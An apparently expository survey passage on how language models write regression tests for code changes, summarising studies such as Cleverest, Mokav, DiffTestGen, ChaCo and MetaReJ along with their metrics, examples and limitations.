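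The bug-repair study by Cai and colleagues shows where such predictions go wrong. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 to predict which lines the bug-exposing tests would run, first in the faulty code and then in each model's own patched version.

The researchers scored each prediction with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of predicted lines that ran, and recall (R) is the share of executed lines that the model predicted. F1 is 2PR / (P + R). If ten lines run and a model predicts eight, six of them correctly, P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67.

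For bugs that the models repaired successfully, the mean F1 on the faulty code was 0.75 for Claude, 0.87 for DeepSeek and 0.87 for GPT-5. On their own patched code, Claude and DeepSeek did slightly better, at 0.78 and 0.92, but GPT-5 fell to 0.71. Some of that drop may reflect changed line numbers rather than worse reading, since a patch can shift every later line.

Two of the researchers then examined the 44 predictions in their sample with an F1 of 0.5 or less. Branches such as `if` and `else` played a part in 39 of them (25 of 28 for Claude, all 11 for DeepSeek and 3 of 5 for GPT-5). This is not very surprising, because every line runs in a function without branches, early exits or exceptions, so there is hardly any way to get the prediction wrong. Still, the result shows that when a model predicts badly, it has usually sent the input down the wrong path. A test writer who makes that mistake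 will have a false idea of what the program does with the input.

### Tests that expect the old program

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar's *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (March 2026) tested how well models write tests for code that someone has just changed, which none of the experiments above did. It used 22,374 program variants and eight models. These were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS and Nemotron-3-Nano.

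Each model first wrote tests for unedited Java and Python programs from Project CodeNet, a public collection, and the researchers kept a program for that model only if every test passed. They continued until they had 100 such programs, spread evenly over four size bands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100 after 180 Java programs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 2,155 Python programs. In 61% of the discarded cases, the tests compiled but failed when run, which the researchers attributed to the models misunderstanding edge cases.

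They then edited the programs automatically. Five kinds of edit changed the behaviour: shifting a loop boundary, swapping "and" with "or", replacing one arithmetic operator with another, swapping two arguments in a call, and giving a variable a different role. Nine other kinds preserved it, such as adding an empty loop, renaming variables misleadingly or removing comments. They gave a fresh session of the model only the edited program and asked for tests that would pass and have high coverage, based entirely on the code provided.

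One Python program reads a number n and then n strings, sorts the strings by length, and prints the number of distinct strings. GPT-5.2 wrote seven tests for the original program, and all passed. The researchers then changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, the reverse of the loop patch, so the loop runs one time fewer and never reads the last string.

In one of its new tests, GPT-5.2 supplied the number 10 and ten strings, increasing in length from one letter to ten. The edited loop runs nine times, so the program prints 9 and never reads the ten-letter string. The test checked for an output of 10 and for the ten-letter string in the list for strings of that length, but that list was empty. The test would have passed on the original program.

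The table gives the averages over all models.

| | Unedited programs | Behaviour-preserving edits | Behaviour-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed per program | none | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Tests per program | 13.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| Test pass rate | 100% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Line coverage | 79.3% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Branch coverage | 76.1% | 69.2% | 60.6% |

The first column shows 100% because of the filter. Haroon and colleagues argue that the filter lets them attribute any later decline to the edits, but a model can get a whole set of tests right partly by luck. A second round of tests for the unedited programs would probably also have scored below 100%, but they do not report one. The behaviour-preserving edits are the closest thing to a control, and the pass rate was 12.4 percentage points lower after edits that changed behaviour than after those. The string-counting example showed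 no such drop. After the researchers added a harmless `else: pass`, 80% of GPT-5.2's tests passed, compared with 82% after the change to the loop.

Of 119,163 tests for programs with changed behaviour, 23,977 failed. Of those failing tests, 23,737 ran the changed code and passed on the original program. The researchers call this residual alignment, meaning that a test written for the changed program asserts the behaviour of the old one. It accounts for 99% of the failures but only about 20% of all the tests. Its share of failures ranged from 98.6% to 100% across the five kinds of edit.

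These numbers are hard to reconcile. After behaviour-preserving edits, about a fifth of the tests failed on average, and they must have failed for reasons other than a change in the program's behaviour. Such failures should be about as common after behaviour-changing edits, and those tests would fail on the original program too. Yet only 240 of the 23,977 failures fell outside residual alignment. Perhaps sets of tests that failed completely lowered the average pass rates but were left out of the count of individual tests. That would also explain why the average pass rate is 66.5% although about 80% of the individual tests passed.

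It is also unclear how often the models read an edit correctly, because some of the passing tests may use inputs that hide the change. For example, if the last string in the input is a repeat, the count is the same whether or not the loop reads it. The study does not report how many of the passing tests would have failed on the original code. A fifth of the tests asserted the old behaviour, so when the edit mattered, the models got it wrong at least that often, and possibly much more often.

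Pass rates differed widely between models. After behaviour-changing edits, the rate was 82.9% for the model named GPT-5 Mini in the results but GPT-5 in the list of models, 56.2% for GPT-5.2 and 40.7% for Nemotron-3-Nano. After behaviour-preserving edits, GPT-5 Mini reached 90.9% and Nemotron-3-Nano 55.9%. Haroon and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score to "memorization over-fitting", but they do not give its reasoning setting. If they left it at the default, the model may have answered without working through the code.

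Coverage varied with the kind of edit. Among edits that changed behaviour, shifting loop boundaries left line coverage highest, at 73.4%. Adding an unused parameter was the most disruptive harmless edit, cutting the average number of tests to 8.1 and line coverage to 65.7%.

### Recall, guesswork or a suspected bug

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models match the code to similar programs from their training and reproduce what those programs do. CodeNet is public, so the models may well have been trained on the original programs. Other research shows that patterns learned in training can override what is in the prompt. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (September 2026) tested whether open-source coding models could use a programming language's formal rules to predict if a program would run without an error. When the researchers altered the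 rules, for example by swapping keywords, accuracy dropped sharply.

But a model could expect 10 even without remembering the program. The edited program still reads n, has separate lists for strings of different lengths and prints a count, so anyone skimming it for the first time would guess that it counts all the strings. Almost all of the text still suggests the old behaviour, and only a small `- 1` shows the change.

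A security study suggests that the rest of the prompt can also mislead a model in the opposite direction, towards reading old code as new. *Lares* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide whether a compiled program already contained a known security patch. One patch to the encryption library OpenSSL replaced a check that the protocol version was at least TLS 1.2 (`>=`) with a check that it was exactly TLS 1.2 (`==`). The model had both versions in its prompt, and it sometimes reported `==` in unpatched code and declared the program safe. The model is from 2024 and was reading code reconstructed from a compiled program, which is harder to follow than normal source code. Li and colleagues also note that it was reliable on patches that add or delete code but occasionally missed subtle edits to existing lines.

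It's also possible, as Haroon and colleagues mention, that GPT-5.2 read `range(n - 1)` correctly and took it for a bug. A program that asks for n strings and reads one fewer looks wrong, and a good test normally asserts what a program should do. However, the prompt asked for tests that pass on the code provided, so a model that had noticed the change should have written 9 even if it thought the code was wrong. That is a good reason to doubt the bug explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because models don't always follow such instructions when they conflict with the usual purpose of a test.

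Two additions to the experiment would separate these explanations. In a separate session, researchers could give the model the edited program and the same ten strings, and ask it to say what the program prints even if the code is incorrect. The standard CRUXEval prompt contains a similar instruction. They could also repeat the experiment with newly written programs that no model can have seen in training.

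| Explanation | Answer when asked what the program prints | Tests that assert the old result, for newly written programs |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the original program | 10 | rare |
| The model guesses from the surrounding code | 10 | common |
| The model takes the edit for a bug | 9 | common |

The direct question may lead the model to trace the code more carefully than it did when writing the test, so researchers could also keep the original prompt and add one sentence saying that the code is correct even where it looks odd. A model that had suspected a bug should switch to 9, while one that had overlooked the edit has less reason to. Wording can matter a great deal in such experiments. When Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on functions that crash on a given input, it named the right exception in 14.8% of cases with the standard prompt and in 80.6% with a prompt that mentioned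 exceptions.

The models in the March study were also at a disadvantage because nobody told them the program had changed. Someone who asks for a test of a patch would normally supply the diff, so the model would not have to find `n - 1` on its own. The coding agents in TestEvo-Bench received the code change, and their tests hardly ever failed on the new version. But they could also run and correct those tests, so the result does not show how much the diff itself helped.

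## Inferring what the patch is for from the diff and its description

A diff shows which lines a developer changed but not why. In the loop example the reason is easy to guess, because a method called `sum` should add up every number. But suppose the project kept a checksum, a number used to detect errors, in the last position of each array. The old loop would then have correctly skipped it, and the same patch would introduce a fault. The diff would be identical, but the correct result for {1, 2, 3} would be 3 instead of 6.

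A diff can also mix edits that the developer needed with edits that introduce a bug. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in cron-utils, a Java library that interprets schedules. A schedule may contain a range that wraps around, such as seconds 20 to 10, which means 20 to 59 and then 0 to 10. One commit (a set of changes saved together in Git) added the call `.withStrictRange()` to the rules for seconds, minutes, hours, days of the month and years, and the library began to reject these ranges. The correct repair removes the call from the first four rules and keeps it for years. Because all five edits add the same call, the best clue to which one was needed is the commit message, "Issue #305: Fix bug regarding bad year handling for next execution".

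GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to repair this bug without seeing the earlier commit, and treated it as an off-by-one error. Without information about the purpose of the change, they applied the usual calendar limits for days and months, shortening the range 1–32 to 1–31 and the range 1–13 to 1–12. But the library needs the extra value to allow steps as long as the whole range.

Developers record the purpose of a change in several places. Linux kernel commit messages, for example, must describe both what changed and why (*CodeFuse-CommitEval*, 2025). An issue report usually adds what a user did and what went wrong. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) had models write commit messages from a diff, with or without the matching issue report. Adding the report improved the messages for every model on every metric. Part of the gain may come from shared wording,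 since developers often reuse an issue's terms in the commit message, but a diff alone clearly omits useful information.

Even an accurate report can suggest the wrong cause. Suppose a user first notices the fault in `sum` on an order for two expensive items and reports, "Wrong total for large orders: expected 2000000000, got 1000000000." This suggests an integer overflow. A model that copies the numbers will write the accidentally good test on {1000000000, 1000000000}. A model that takes only the idea of large numbers may write the useless test on {2147483647, 0}.

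Other descriptions are wrong. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* uses the term message-code inconsistency for a commit message that omits, exaggerates or misrepresents part of the change. In one of its examples, the message described a routine update, but the diff also added a harmful dependency (outside software that the program relies on). Someone who wrote tests from that message would have little reason to look at the dependency.

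### Cleverest: tests from a message and a diff

*Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation* (final version July 2026) measured how much models depend on the description and how much on the code. The researchers built a tool called Cleverest and tried it on 72 commits to eight programs: the JavaScript interpreters Mujs and JerryScript, the PHP interpreter, MicroPython, the XML library Libxml2, the JSON processor jq, the theorem prover Z3 and the PDF library Poppler. For each of 36 known bugs, mostly memory errors, the set includes the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it.

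The model writes an input for the whole program, such as a short piece of JavaScript for Mujs, rather than a unit test. It doesn't have to state an expected result, because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects memory errors while the program runs. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can target the changed behaviour, without also requiring it to predict the right output.

The prompt gives the name of the program and the command that will run the input. Its instructions are to write an input that triggers the bug only in the version after the commit if the commit introduced the bug, or only in the version before it if the commit fixed the bug. The prompt then gives the commit message and the diff, with a few unchanged lines around each edit. The model gets no other source code.

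Cleverest runs the input on both versions. If the bug does not appear, the next prompt includes the failed input, its output and the changed lines it executed. For example, one Mujs commit changed how the program reads whole numbers from text. The first attempt, `print(parseInt("123abc", 10));`, executed some of the changed lines, but both versions printed 123. The model gets up to five attempts, and the researchers repeated the procedure ten times for each commit.

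Each run receives a score from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the input never reaches the changed code
- 1 if it executes at least one changed line
- 2 if the two versions also produce different output or return codes
- 3 if it triggers the bug on the intended version and not on the other

*Can LLM Generate Regression Tests for Software Commits?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, linked these levels to a standard account of how tests expose faults. A test must reach the faulty code, put the program into a wrong state, carry that error through to the output and reveal it to whoever checks. In the loop example, {2147483647, 0} would score 1 because it runs the changed line but gives the same total on both versions.

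A run that reaches one level has also reached the levels below it, so the mean score is the sum of the shares of runs that reach each of the three levels. Each row of the table combines 360 GPT-4o runs, ten for each commit.

| Type of commit | Reached changed code | Changed the output | Triggered the bug | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-introducing | 77.5% | 42.5% | 16.7% | 1.37 |
| Bug-fixing | 61.4% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 1.27 |

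At least one of the ten runs triggered the bug for 7 of the 36 bug-introducing commits and 13 of the 36 bug-fixing ones. Poppler was especially hard because an input that breaks the PDF format's strict rules may never reach the changed code.

### The message without the code, and the code without the message

The researchers then removed parts of the prompt or replaced the model. The table gives the mean scores.

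| Setting | Bug-introducing | Bug-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, message and diff | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o, message only | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o, diff only | 1.36 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o, message and diff, no feedback from runs | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o mini, message and diff | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, message and diff | 1.62 | 1.62 |

For bug fixes, the message and the diff complement each other. The diff of one Mujs fix contains the exact escape sequences (character codes that start with a backslash) that the developers had to handle, but the message does not. The message of a MicroPython fix, "Fix int.to_bytes() buffer size check", identifies the function and the problem, which are hard to work out from the edited lines.

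For bug-introducing commits, removing the diff barely changes the score, and even raises it slightly. Developers describe what they meant to do, so the message can't mention a bug they overlooked, but the diff often contains the faulty code. A model that analysed this code carefully should do better with the diff than without it, but GPT-4o didn't. It seems to have used the diff mainly to find out which feature had changed, which the message usually made clear anyway. It did need one or the other, since removing both lowered the mean over all commits from 1.32 to 0.63 and the number of bugs from 20 to 4.

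DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025 that reasons before it answers, triggered 10 of the introduced bugs and 20 of the fixed ones. The researchers did not test it with only the message or only the diff, so its higher score could come from understanding the code better or from writing better inputs. Newer models may also rely less on the message than GPT-4o did.

Many of GPT-4o's failed inputs were aimed at the right feature. The researchers gave the failed inputs to a fuzzer, a program that makes random changes to an input and runs each new version. Within 24 hours, it turned 96 of 143 failed inputs for bug-introducing commits, and 54 of 83 for bug-fixing commits, into inputs that triggered the bug. These figures come from the 50 commits on which the researchers could also run WAFLGo, a fuzzer designed to test code changes. On those commits, WAFLGo and Cleverest each found 18 bugs on their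 own, while Cleverest combined with the ordinary fuzzer found 38.

Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison in program repair, where the code changes helped more than the commit messages. Of 200 bugs introduced by earlier commits, GPT-4o repaired 24 without any information about those commits, 28 with their messages, 34 with their code changes and 39 with both. The code may have helped more in this task because repairing such a bug can mean undoing part of the earlier change, so the old code may already contain much of the answer.

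### What a few words can do

The messages for Z3's four bug-fixing commits contain only "fix" and an issue number, while messages in the other programs average 38 words. Only 5 of the 40 runs on these commits reached the changed code, and none changed the output, even though GPT-4o had the diff. Z3 reads logical formulas, which may be hard to write whatever the message contains, so this comparison alone does not prove that the short messages caused these results.

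A separate experiment on bug-fixing commits changed only the commit message and gave GPT-4o no code. For the 29 commits where the original message did not always lead to a bug-triggering input, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a fuller message from the commit and the bug report. They then checked that it contained the key facts about the bug. The new messages were on average 17 words longer, and at most 43.

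Scores rose for 17 of the 29 commits, fell slightly for 2 and stayed the same for 10. GPT-4o now produced an input that triggered the bug for 5 of the 14 commits where it had never reached the changed code. Including the commits whose original messages were already good enough, it could trigger 18 of the 36 bugs from a description alone.

The researchers also removed key details, usually only a word or two, from 22 messages, and scores fell for 11 of them. The table shows how closely the inputs followed the wording.

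| Program | Change to the message | Input before | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mujs | adds that the crash occurs when `Function.prototype` becomes a string | `Function.prototype.call.name;` reaches the code | `String(Function.prototype);` triggers the bug |
| JerryScript | adds that the misplaced asterisk follows an async private method declaration | `class A { #private* }` misses the code | `class C { async #*foo() {} }` triggers the bug |
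| JerryScript | removes the word "eval-ed" | a function defined through `eval` triggers the bug | a function defined directly only reaches the code |

The original Mujs message gave the cause of the crash, a `name` without a starting value, but not how a user could trigger it. A developer who knows the code could work that out, but GPT-4o had only the message and tried to read a `name` property.

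In the earlier Z3 example, GPT-4o wrote a test about integer arithmetic because it had only "fix #7252" to work from. The fuller message mentioned a crash with nested `re.loop` expressions, which describe repeated text, when both have the bounds 0 and 1. Given the fuller message, GPT-4o nested two such expressions, and Z3 crashed. Someone who had never seen Z3's source code could have written the same test from the message.

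A good test is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the patch. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could write good tests without the code, but not that it ignored the code when it had both the diff and the description. However, adding the diff made no difference for the bug-introducing commits, which suggests that GPT-4o got little from the code even when it had both. A model that works this way has little protection against a bad description, because it has no understanding of the code to check the description against.

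The fuller messages were also better than what developers normally write, and they drew on bug reports, which often state the conditions that trigger a bug. The result is most relevant to test writers who have such a report, as in SWT-Bench. Test writers who have only the patch and a short message are in a situation closer to the one with Z3.

### Descriptions that point to the wrong place

The Cleverest experiment used vague messages but no false ones. Most of the evidence on misleading descriptions comes from related tasks. For instance, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar included misleading variable names among the harmless edits in their study of changed programs.

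In Ho and colleagues' repair study, GPT-4o changed the wrong line because of a test's name. The failing test was called `leftInputUnclosed()`, and GPT-4o either removed `this.input.close()` or put a condition around it. The correct fix replaced `this.output.close()` with `this.output.flush()`, which writes out any waiting data without closing the output. GPT-4o missed the real cause even though it had the failing test's error message and information about the commit that introduced the bug.

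This was one of 59 failed repairs that two of the researchers sorted by cause. The largest category, at 44%, was wrong diagnosis. Misleading test names were one of several reasons for the wrong diagnoses, along with confusing error messages and limited reasoning, and the researchers did not count each reason separately. A name also matters less to someone who can run the program and see which line causes the failure.

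Sometimes the misleading description comes from another model. *CAMGen* (2026), a study of model-written commit messages, found cases in which the model wrote an incorrect message although the diff and the surrounding code contained the evidence for a correct one. If a second model then writes tests from that message, it starts with the first model's mistake. (A message that differs from the developer's is not necessarily wrong, because people can describe the same change in several valid ways.)

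*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review in which a Java patch replaces a call that fetches a user with one that lets the program continue while it waits. The model's review comment warned of SQL injection, an attack in which someone smuggles database commands into a program's input. The patch contains no database query. It does pass a user's ID to a function, as the old code did, and this often appears in real cases of SQL injection. A test writer who trusted the comment might supply a malicious ID and check that nothing bad happens. That test would probably pass on both the old and new code without testing the new way of waiting.

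To see how common such comments are, the researchers collected 143 review comments by Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 on 97 pull requests at the software company Atlassian. They judged that 32 (22%) contained at least one claim that the diff did not support. A comment counted even if only part of it was unsupported, and a claim that goes beyond the diff may still be true of the rest of the program, so the 22% is not exactly a rate of misreadings.

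The researchers also had models check the comments against the diff. Gemini 3 did best, with an F1 of 0.85, when the prompt told it to look for evidence both for and against each comment before deciding. GPT-5.1 reached 0.76 with the same prompt. The checks were less good at identifying comments that developers found useful. Of 557 separate comments that developers had rated, 66% had a thumbs-up. Among those that the models judged to be supported by the diff, 67% to 72% did, depending on the model and prompt.

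### Questioning a model about its explanation

An explanation of a repair can mislead a test writer in the same way. Nguyen Tung and colleagues turned their questions about rewritten programs into MetaReJ, a method for detecting incorrect explanations, and tried it on the three older repair systems. MetaReJ looks for contradictions in what the model writes, so it needs neither a correct answer nor a second model.

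MetaReJ uses five versions of the faulty program that keep the bug and five that have a different bug, and runs the available tests to check that each version fails as intended. The model explains how to repair each version, with its own original patch included in the prompt as a reminder of its earlier position. It then judges whether that explanation applies to the original program. A wrong answer counts as one contradiction and "not sure" as half. If the total for the ten answers is more than five, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

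Between 88% and 96% of the flagged explanations were incorrect, depending on the repair system. These figures are high partly because most of the explanations, flagged or not, were incorrect. For ThinkRepair, precision was 96%, but flagging every explanation would have given 87.5%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, ranged from 0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.17 for the best of the older methods tested.

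The method found between 50% and 72% of the incorrect explanations, so an explanation it doesn't flag may well be wrong. The published rates imply that about 42% of the unflagged explanations were wrong for ReInFix, the most accurate of the three repair systems, and about 72% for ThinkRepair. The correlation fell for all three systems when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether the explanations applied.

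Most of the misses that the researchers examined occurred because the model repeated its mistake. One example is a Java method that builds random strings, optionally from an array of allowed characters. The bug is that the method does not check whether this array is missing or empty. ThinkRepair, running on CodeLlama 13B, attributed the bug to the condition `start == 0 && end == 0` and proposed replacing "and" with "or". When MetaReJ rewrote the program without changing its behaviour, the model gave the same explanation and answered that it applied to the original. When MetaReJ removed the condition, the model gave a different explanation and correctly answered that this one did not apply.

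Neither answer was a contradiction, so MetaReJ did not flag the explanation. A test based on that explanation would vary `start` and `end` but would probably never supply an empty array.

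## Choosing an input that shows the difference

A test can detect a patch only if its input makes the old and new versions of the code behave differently. Such inputs are easy to find for the loop patch, because any array that doesn't end in zero will do. They are rare for other patches, and a model that misunderstands the change, or understands only part of it, is unlikely to find one by chance.

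### Reaching the change is only the first condition

The input must first reach the changed code. It must then make the program's state (the values of its variables and the path it takes) differ between the two versions. That difference must last until it affects something the test checks. Software testers call these conditions reachability, infection and propagation, and Cleverest scores inputs based on the same idea.

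The conditions come from research on faults. Thompson, Richardson and Clarke (1993), in *An Information Flow Model of Fault Detection*, trace them to a 1984 model by Morell, in which a fault creates an error and the error propagates to the output. Offutt's 1988 version made reaching the faulty statement a separate condition. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described how to estimate how likely a piece of code is to run, to affect the program's data and to affect its output.

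These researchers wanted to explain coincidental correctness, in which faulty code runs but the output is still right. Thompson and colleagues call it very common, and point out that if it were rare, tests that execute every statement would find most faults. In one of their examples, a wrong value disappears when the program multiplies it by zero. In another, a wrong value sends the program down the wrong branch, which happens to compute the same result as the right one.

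Qi, Roychoudhury and Liang (2010), in *Test Generation to Expose Changes in Evolving Programs*, applied the conditions to patches. Slightly rearranged, their example takes a whole number `x` and outputs `o`:

```java
if (x <= 0) {
    o = -1;
} else {
    y = 3;            // the patch changes this to y = 2
    if (x - y > 0) {
        o = y;
    } else {
        o = 0;
    }
}
if (x > 20) {
    o = 10;
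}
```

| Input | Old output | New output | What happens to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | the program never reaches the change |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | `y` differs, but the comparison is false in both versions |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | the comparison is false in the old version and true in the new one |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | the program outputs `y` itself |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | `o` differs until the last step overwrites it |

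Only the numbers from 3 to 20 reveal this patch's effect. Qi and colleagues' method finds one of them by solving constraints, without using any information about the patch's purpose. It runs the program on an input such as −1, records the condition at each branch, and solves for an input that leads to the change, such as 1. With that input, the difference in `y` doesn't affect the comparison, so the method looks for a number that makes the comparison come out differently in the two versions. That requires x − 2 > 0 but not x − 3 > 0, so x must be 3.

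In the loop example, an empty array reaches the changed loop condition, but the condition is false in both versions, so the state never differs. With the input {2147483647, 0}, the state does differ, because the corrected loop runs once more to visit the last element. That element is zero, so only the loop counter differs, and it is discarded when the method returns. The input {1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions if the test checks the exact total, which is 3 in the original version and 6 in the corrected one. A test that only asserted a positive total would pass on both.

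### From a belief to an input

A language model usually chooses an input based on how it interprets the patch. If it mistakes the loop patch for an overflow fix, it will look for arrays with a large total. It may well happen to pick one that shows the difference, because most arrays don't end in zero. A misreading is therefore more likely to lead to a bad choice of input when the inputs that show the difference are rare.

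Interpreting a code change correctly helps a model choose a good test input, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a model that correctly identifies an error in the loop bound may test the empty array as a boundary case, which doesn't distinguish the two versions.

Very few inputs show the difference between the faulty and fixed versions of Mockito-22, a bug from the Java testing library Mockito that Cai and colleagues included in their study. The method `areEqual` compares two objects. The faulty version first handles null values, then arrays, and passes everything else to the first object's `equals` method. The developers fixed it by adding a check at the start, `o1 == o2`, which immediately returns true if both references point to the same object.

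Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a test called `shouldHandleNullComparisons`, with five comparisons that each involve at least one null. Four compare null with an object or an array. In those cases the new check is false, and the program continues as before. The fifth compares null with null, and the two versions take different paths but both return true.

Cai and colleagues write that a test needs two references to the same non-null object, but the code shows that this is usually not enough. If a test compares an ordinary string with itself, the faulty version calls the string's `equals` method, which also returns true. The two versions differ only for an object whose `equals` method wrongly returns false or crashes when the program compares the object with itself. A model could therefore read the added line correctly, write the obvious test, and still get a pass-to-pass result.

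Claude may have misidentified the bug as a problem with null values, or it may have identified it correctly but added a test for a different case.

In Cai and colleagues' sample, 56 tests passed on both versions, and only 7 of them failed to reach the faulty code. But the models were given the faulty functions. In a large project, finding a way to call the changed code can be much harder.

### Mokav: running both versions

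A test writer who has both versions of the code can check an input by running it on each. The writer doesn't need to know the expected result, because any difference in output shows that the input distinguishes the two versions. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this in a loop with a language model.

Mokav starts with two versions of a Python program and an example input that gives the same output on both. It runs both versions on the example and looks for a variable that takes some value in one version but never in the other. Etemadi and colleagues call this an execution difference, as opposed to a functional difference, which is visible in the output. In the terms used above, the example has infected the state, but the difference hasn't propagated to the output.

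The prompt contains both programs, a description of each that the model wrote earlier, the example with its output, and the execution difference if there is one. The model proposes ten inputs, and Mokav runs them on both versions. If none of them produces different outputs, Mokav reports what happened with the first input and prompts the model for more, for up to ten rounds.

One pair of programs takes the lengths of four sticks and reports whether any three of them can form a triangle. The patch corrects the spelling of one possible answer from "SIGMENT" to "SEGMENT". Both versions print "TRIANGLE" for the example input, 4 2 1 3. Mokav found the input 5 2 1 3, which allows no triangle and makes the original version print "SIGMENT" and the patched version print "SEGMENT".

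The researchers tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of programs from the competition website Codeforces. Each pair is a programmer's last wrong answer to a problem and their first correct one. With GPT-3.5, Mokav found an input that distinguished the two programs for 58.9% of the pairs in the first round and 81.7% after ten rounds. Pynguin, a search-based test generator, found one for 4.9%. A version of an older method called Differential Prompting, which showed the model only one of the programs and requested 100 inputs at once, found one for 37.3%.

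The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the prompt or changed the model.

| Setting | Pairs distinguished |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, full prompt | 81.7% |
| GPT-3.5, no descriptions of the programs | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5, no information from running the inputs | 79.4% |
| GPT-3.5, no example input and no information from runs | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o, full prompt | 85.5% |

The execution differences, which the tool was designed around, add only about two percentage points. The example matters far more, mainly because it shows the model what a valid input looks like. Without it, GPT-3.5 did worse when given both programs than Differential Prompting did with one. Some of the gain over ten rounds probably also comes from allowing up to 100 attempts instead of 10. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-3.5 understood the changes, and GPT-3.5 is far less capable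 than the models of 2026.

There were 178 pairs that no setting solved. In one of them, the first program computes `int(n / k)` and the second `int(n // k)`, and the next line checks whether the result is odd. In Python, `/` produces a floating-point number, which is exact only up to about 16 digits, while `//` keeps every digit of a whole number. The results are the same for ordinary inputs, but with n = 9007199254740993 and k = 1, the first program gets 9007199254740992, which is even, and the second gets 9007199254740993, which is odd. If n is one smaller, both programs get the same number. A model may correctly identify that the patch is about precision in very large numbers and still choose an input that is off by one. An agent that can run code could search for a number that works.

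### DiffTestGen: finding a way in

Codeforces programs are short and take their input directly, but in a large library, the changed code may sit in an internal function that users aren't supposed to call. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, July 2026) addresses this problem.

Their tool takes the diff from a pull request to a Python project, identifies the changed functions and works out how a test can reach each one. For a public function, it finds the import statement and the documentation of the class the function belongs to. For an internal function, it traces the calls backwards to public functions and keeps up to five of the shortest routes. For example, one patch to the data-conversion library marshmallow changes the internal function `_run_validator`, and the tool finds that a test can reach it by calling `validate`.

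The model receives this information with the diff and, if there is room, the old and new code of the changed functions. It writes about 20 tests, which then go through two repair loops:

1. The tool checks that each test is valid Python and doesn't call internal functions directly. If a test fails this check, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to correct it.
2. The tool runs the remaining tests on both versions. The model again gets up to five attempts to repair a test that crashes. A test counts as repaired if it runs on at least one version, because a crash on the other may be the very difference the tool is looking for.

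An outer loop then measures how much of the change the tests executed. Hu and colleagues call this union coverage, and it works like the change coverage in SWT-Bench.

If some lines are still uncovered, the tool picks the earlier test that came closest to reaching them, marks each line of the code as covered or not yet covered, and prompts the model for more tests. It stops when coverage reaches 100% or no longer improves.

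The two versions behave differently if they print different output, if only one ends in an error, or if both end in errors of different types. The tool ignores incidental differences such as timestamps. It also reruns every test and discards those whose results change between runs.

A misreading does less harm under this definition. In the loop example, the test on {2147483647, 1} had a suitable input but a wrong expected result. If the test had only printed the total, without checking it, DiffTestGen would have reported a difference.

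The researchers compared their tool, DiffTestGen, with Testora, an earlier tool that also looks for differences between versions, on 439 pull requests to Keras, marshmallow, pandas and SciPy. To make sure that DiffTestGen didn't do better just because it wrote more tests, they added Testora++, which requests 100 tests for each pull request instead of 20. All the tools used GPT-5-mini.

| Tool | Tests written | Pull requests with a difference | Union coverage |
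|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 14,129 | 251 | 77.1% |
| Testora++ | 66,948 | 277 | 80.7% |
| Testora with coverage feedback | 14,988 | 261 | 80.7% |
| Testora with access information | 14,120 | 330 | 85.8% |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 15,055 | 350 | 92.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from telling the model how to reach the code. For example, one pull request added a single line to an image-processing function in Keras. The model may have understood that line, but every test from Testora and Testora++ stopped with an error because the model tried to import a module that didn't exist.

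For 69 of the pull requests, none of the three tools found a difference. Many of these pull requests reorganised code or improved type labels, so there may have been no difference to find. DiffTestGen also missed 20 pull requests for which Testora or Testora++ did find a difference.

The outer loop only helps to meet the first of the three conditions. If the model's tests for the loop patch all ended in zero, union coverage would be 100% and DiffTestGen would stop without finding a difference. With 20 tests this is unlikely for such a simple patch, but it could easily happen with a patch like Mockito-22.

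### Aiming at lines that no test has run

Zhou, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) made coverage itself the goal in *Change And Cover*. Their tool, ChaCo, looks for changed lines that a project's existing tests don't execute. It marks these lines for the model, supplies related tests as a guide, and runs each new test on the patched version. If the test fails or adds no coverage, the model revises it, for up to three rounds.

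ChaCo, using GPT-4o-mini, added test coverage for 65 of 145 pull requests to SciPy, pandas and the quantum-computing library Qiskit. It closed the coverage gap completely for about 30% of the 145. These projects already had extensive tests, so the lines those tests missed were probably among the harder ones to reach.

ChaCo treats the patch as correct and never runs its tests on the old version. It would accept the test on {2147483647, 0} if no other test had executed the loop. Two reviewers rated tests for 30 pull requests on their likely value in catching later bugs. The average was 4.53 out of 5, but the reviewers noted that some tests had weak assertions or none.

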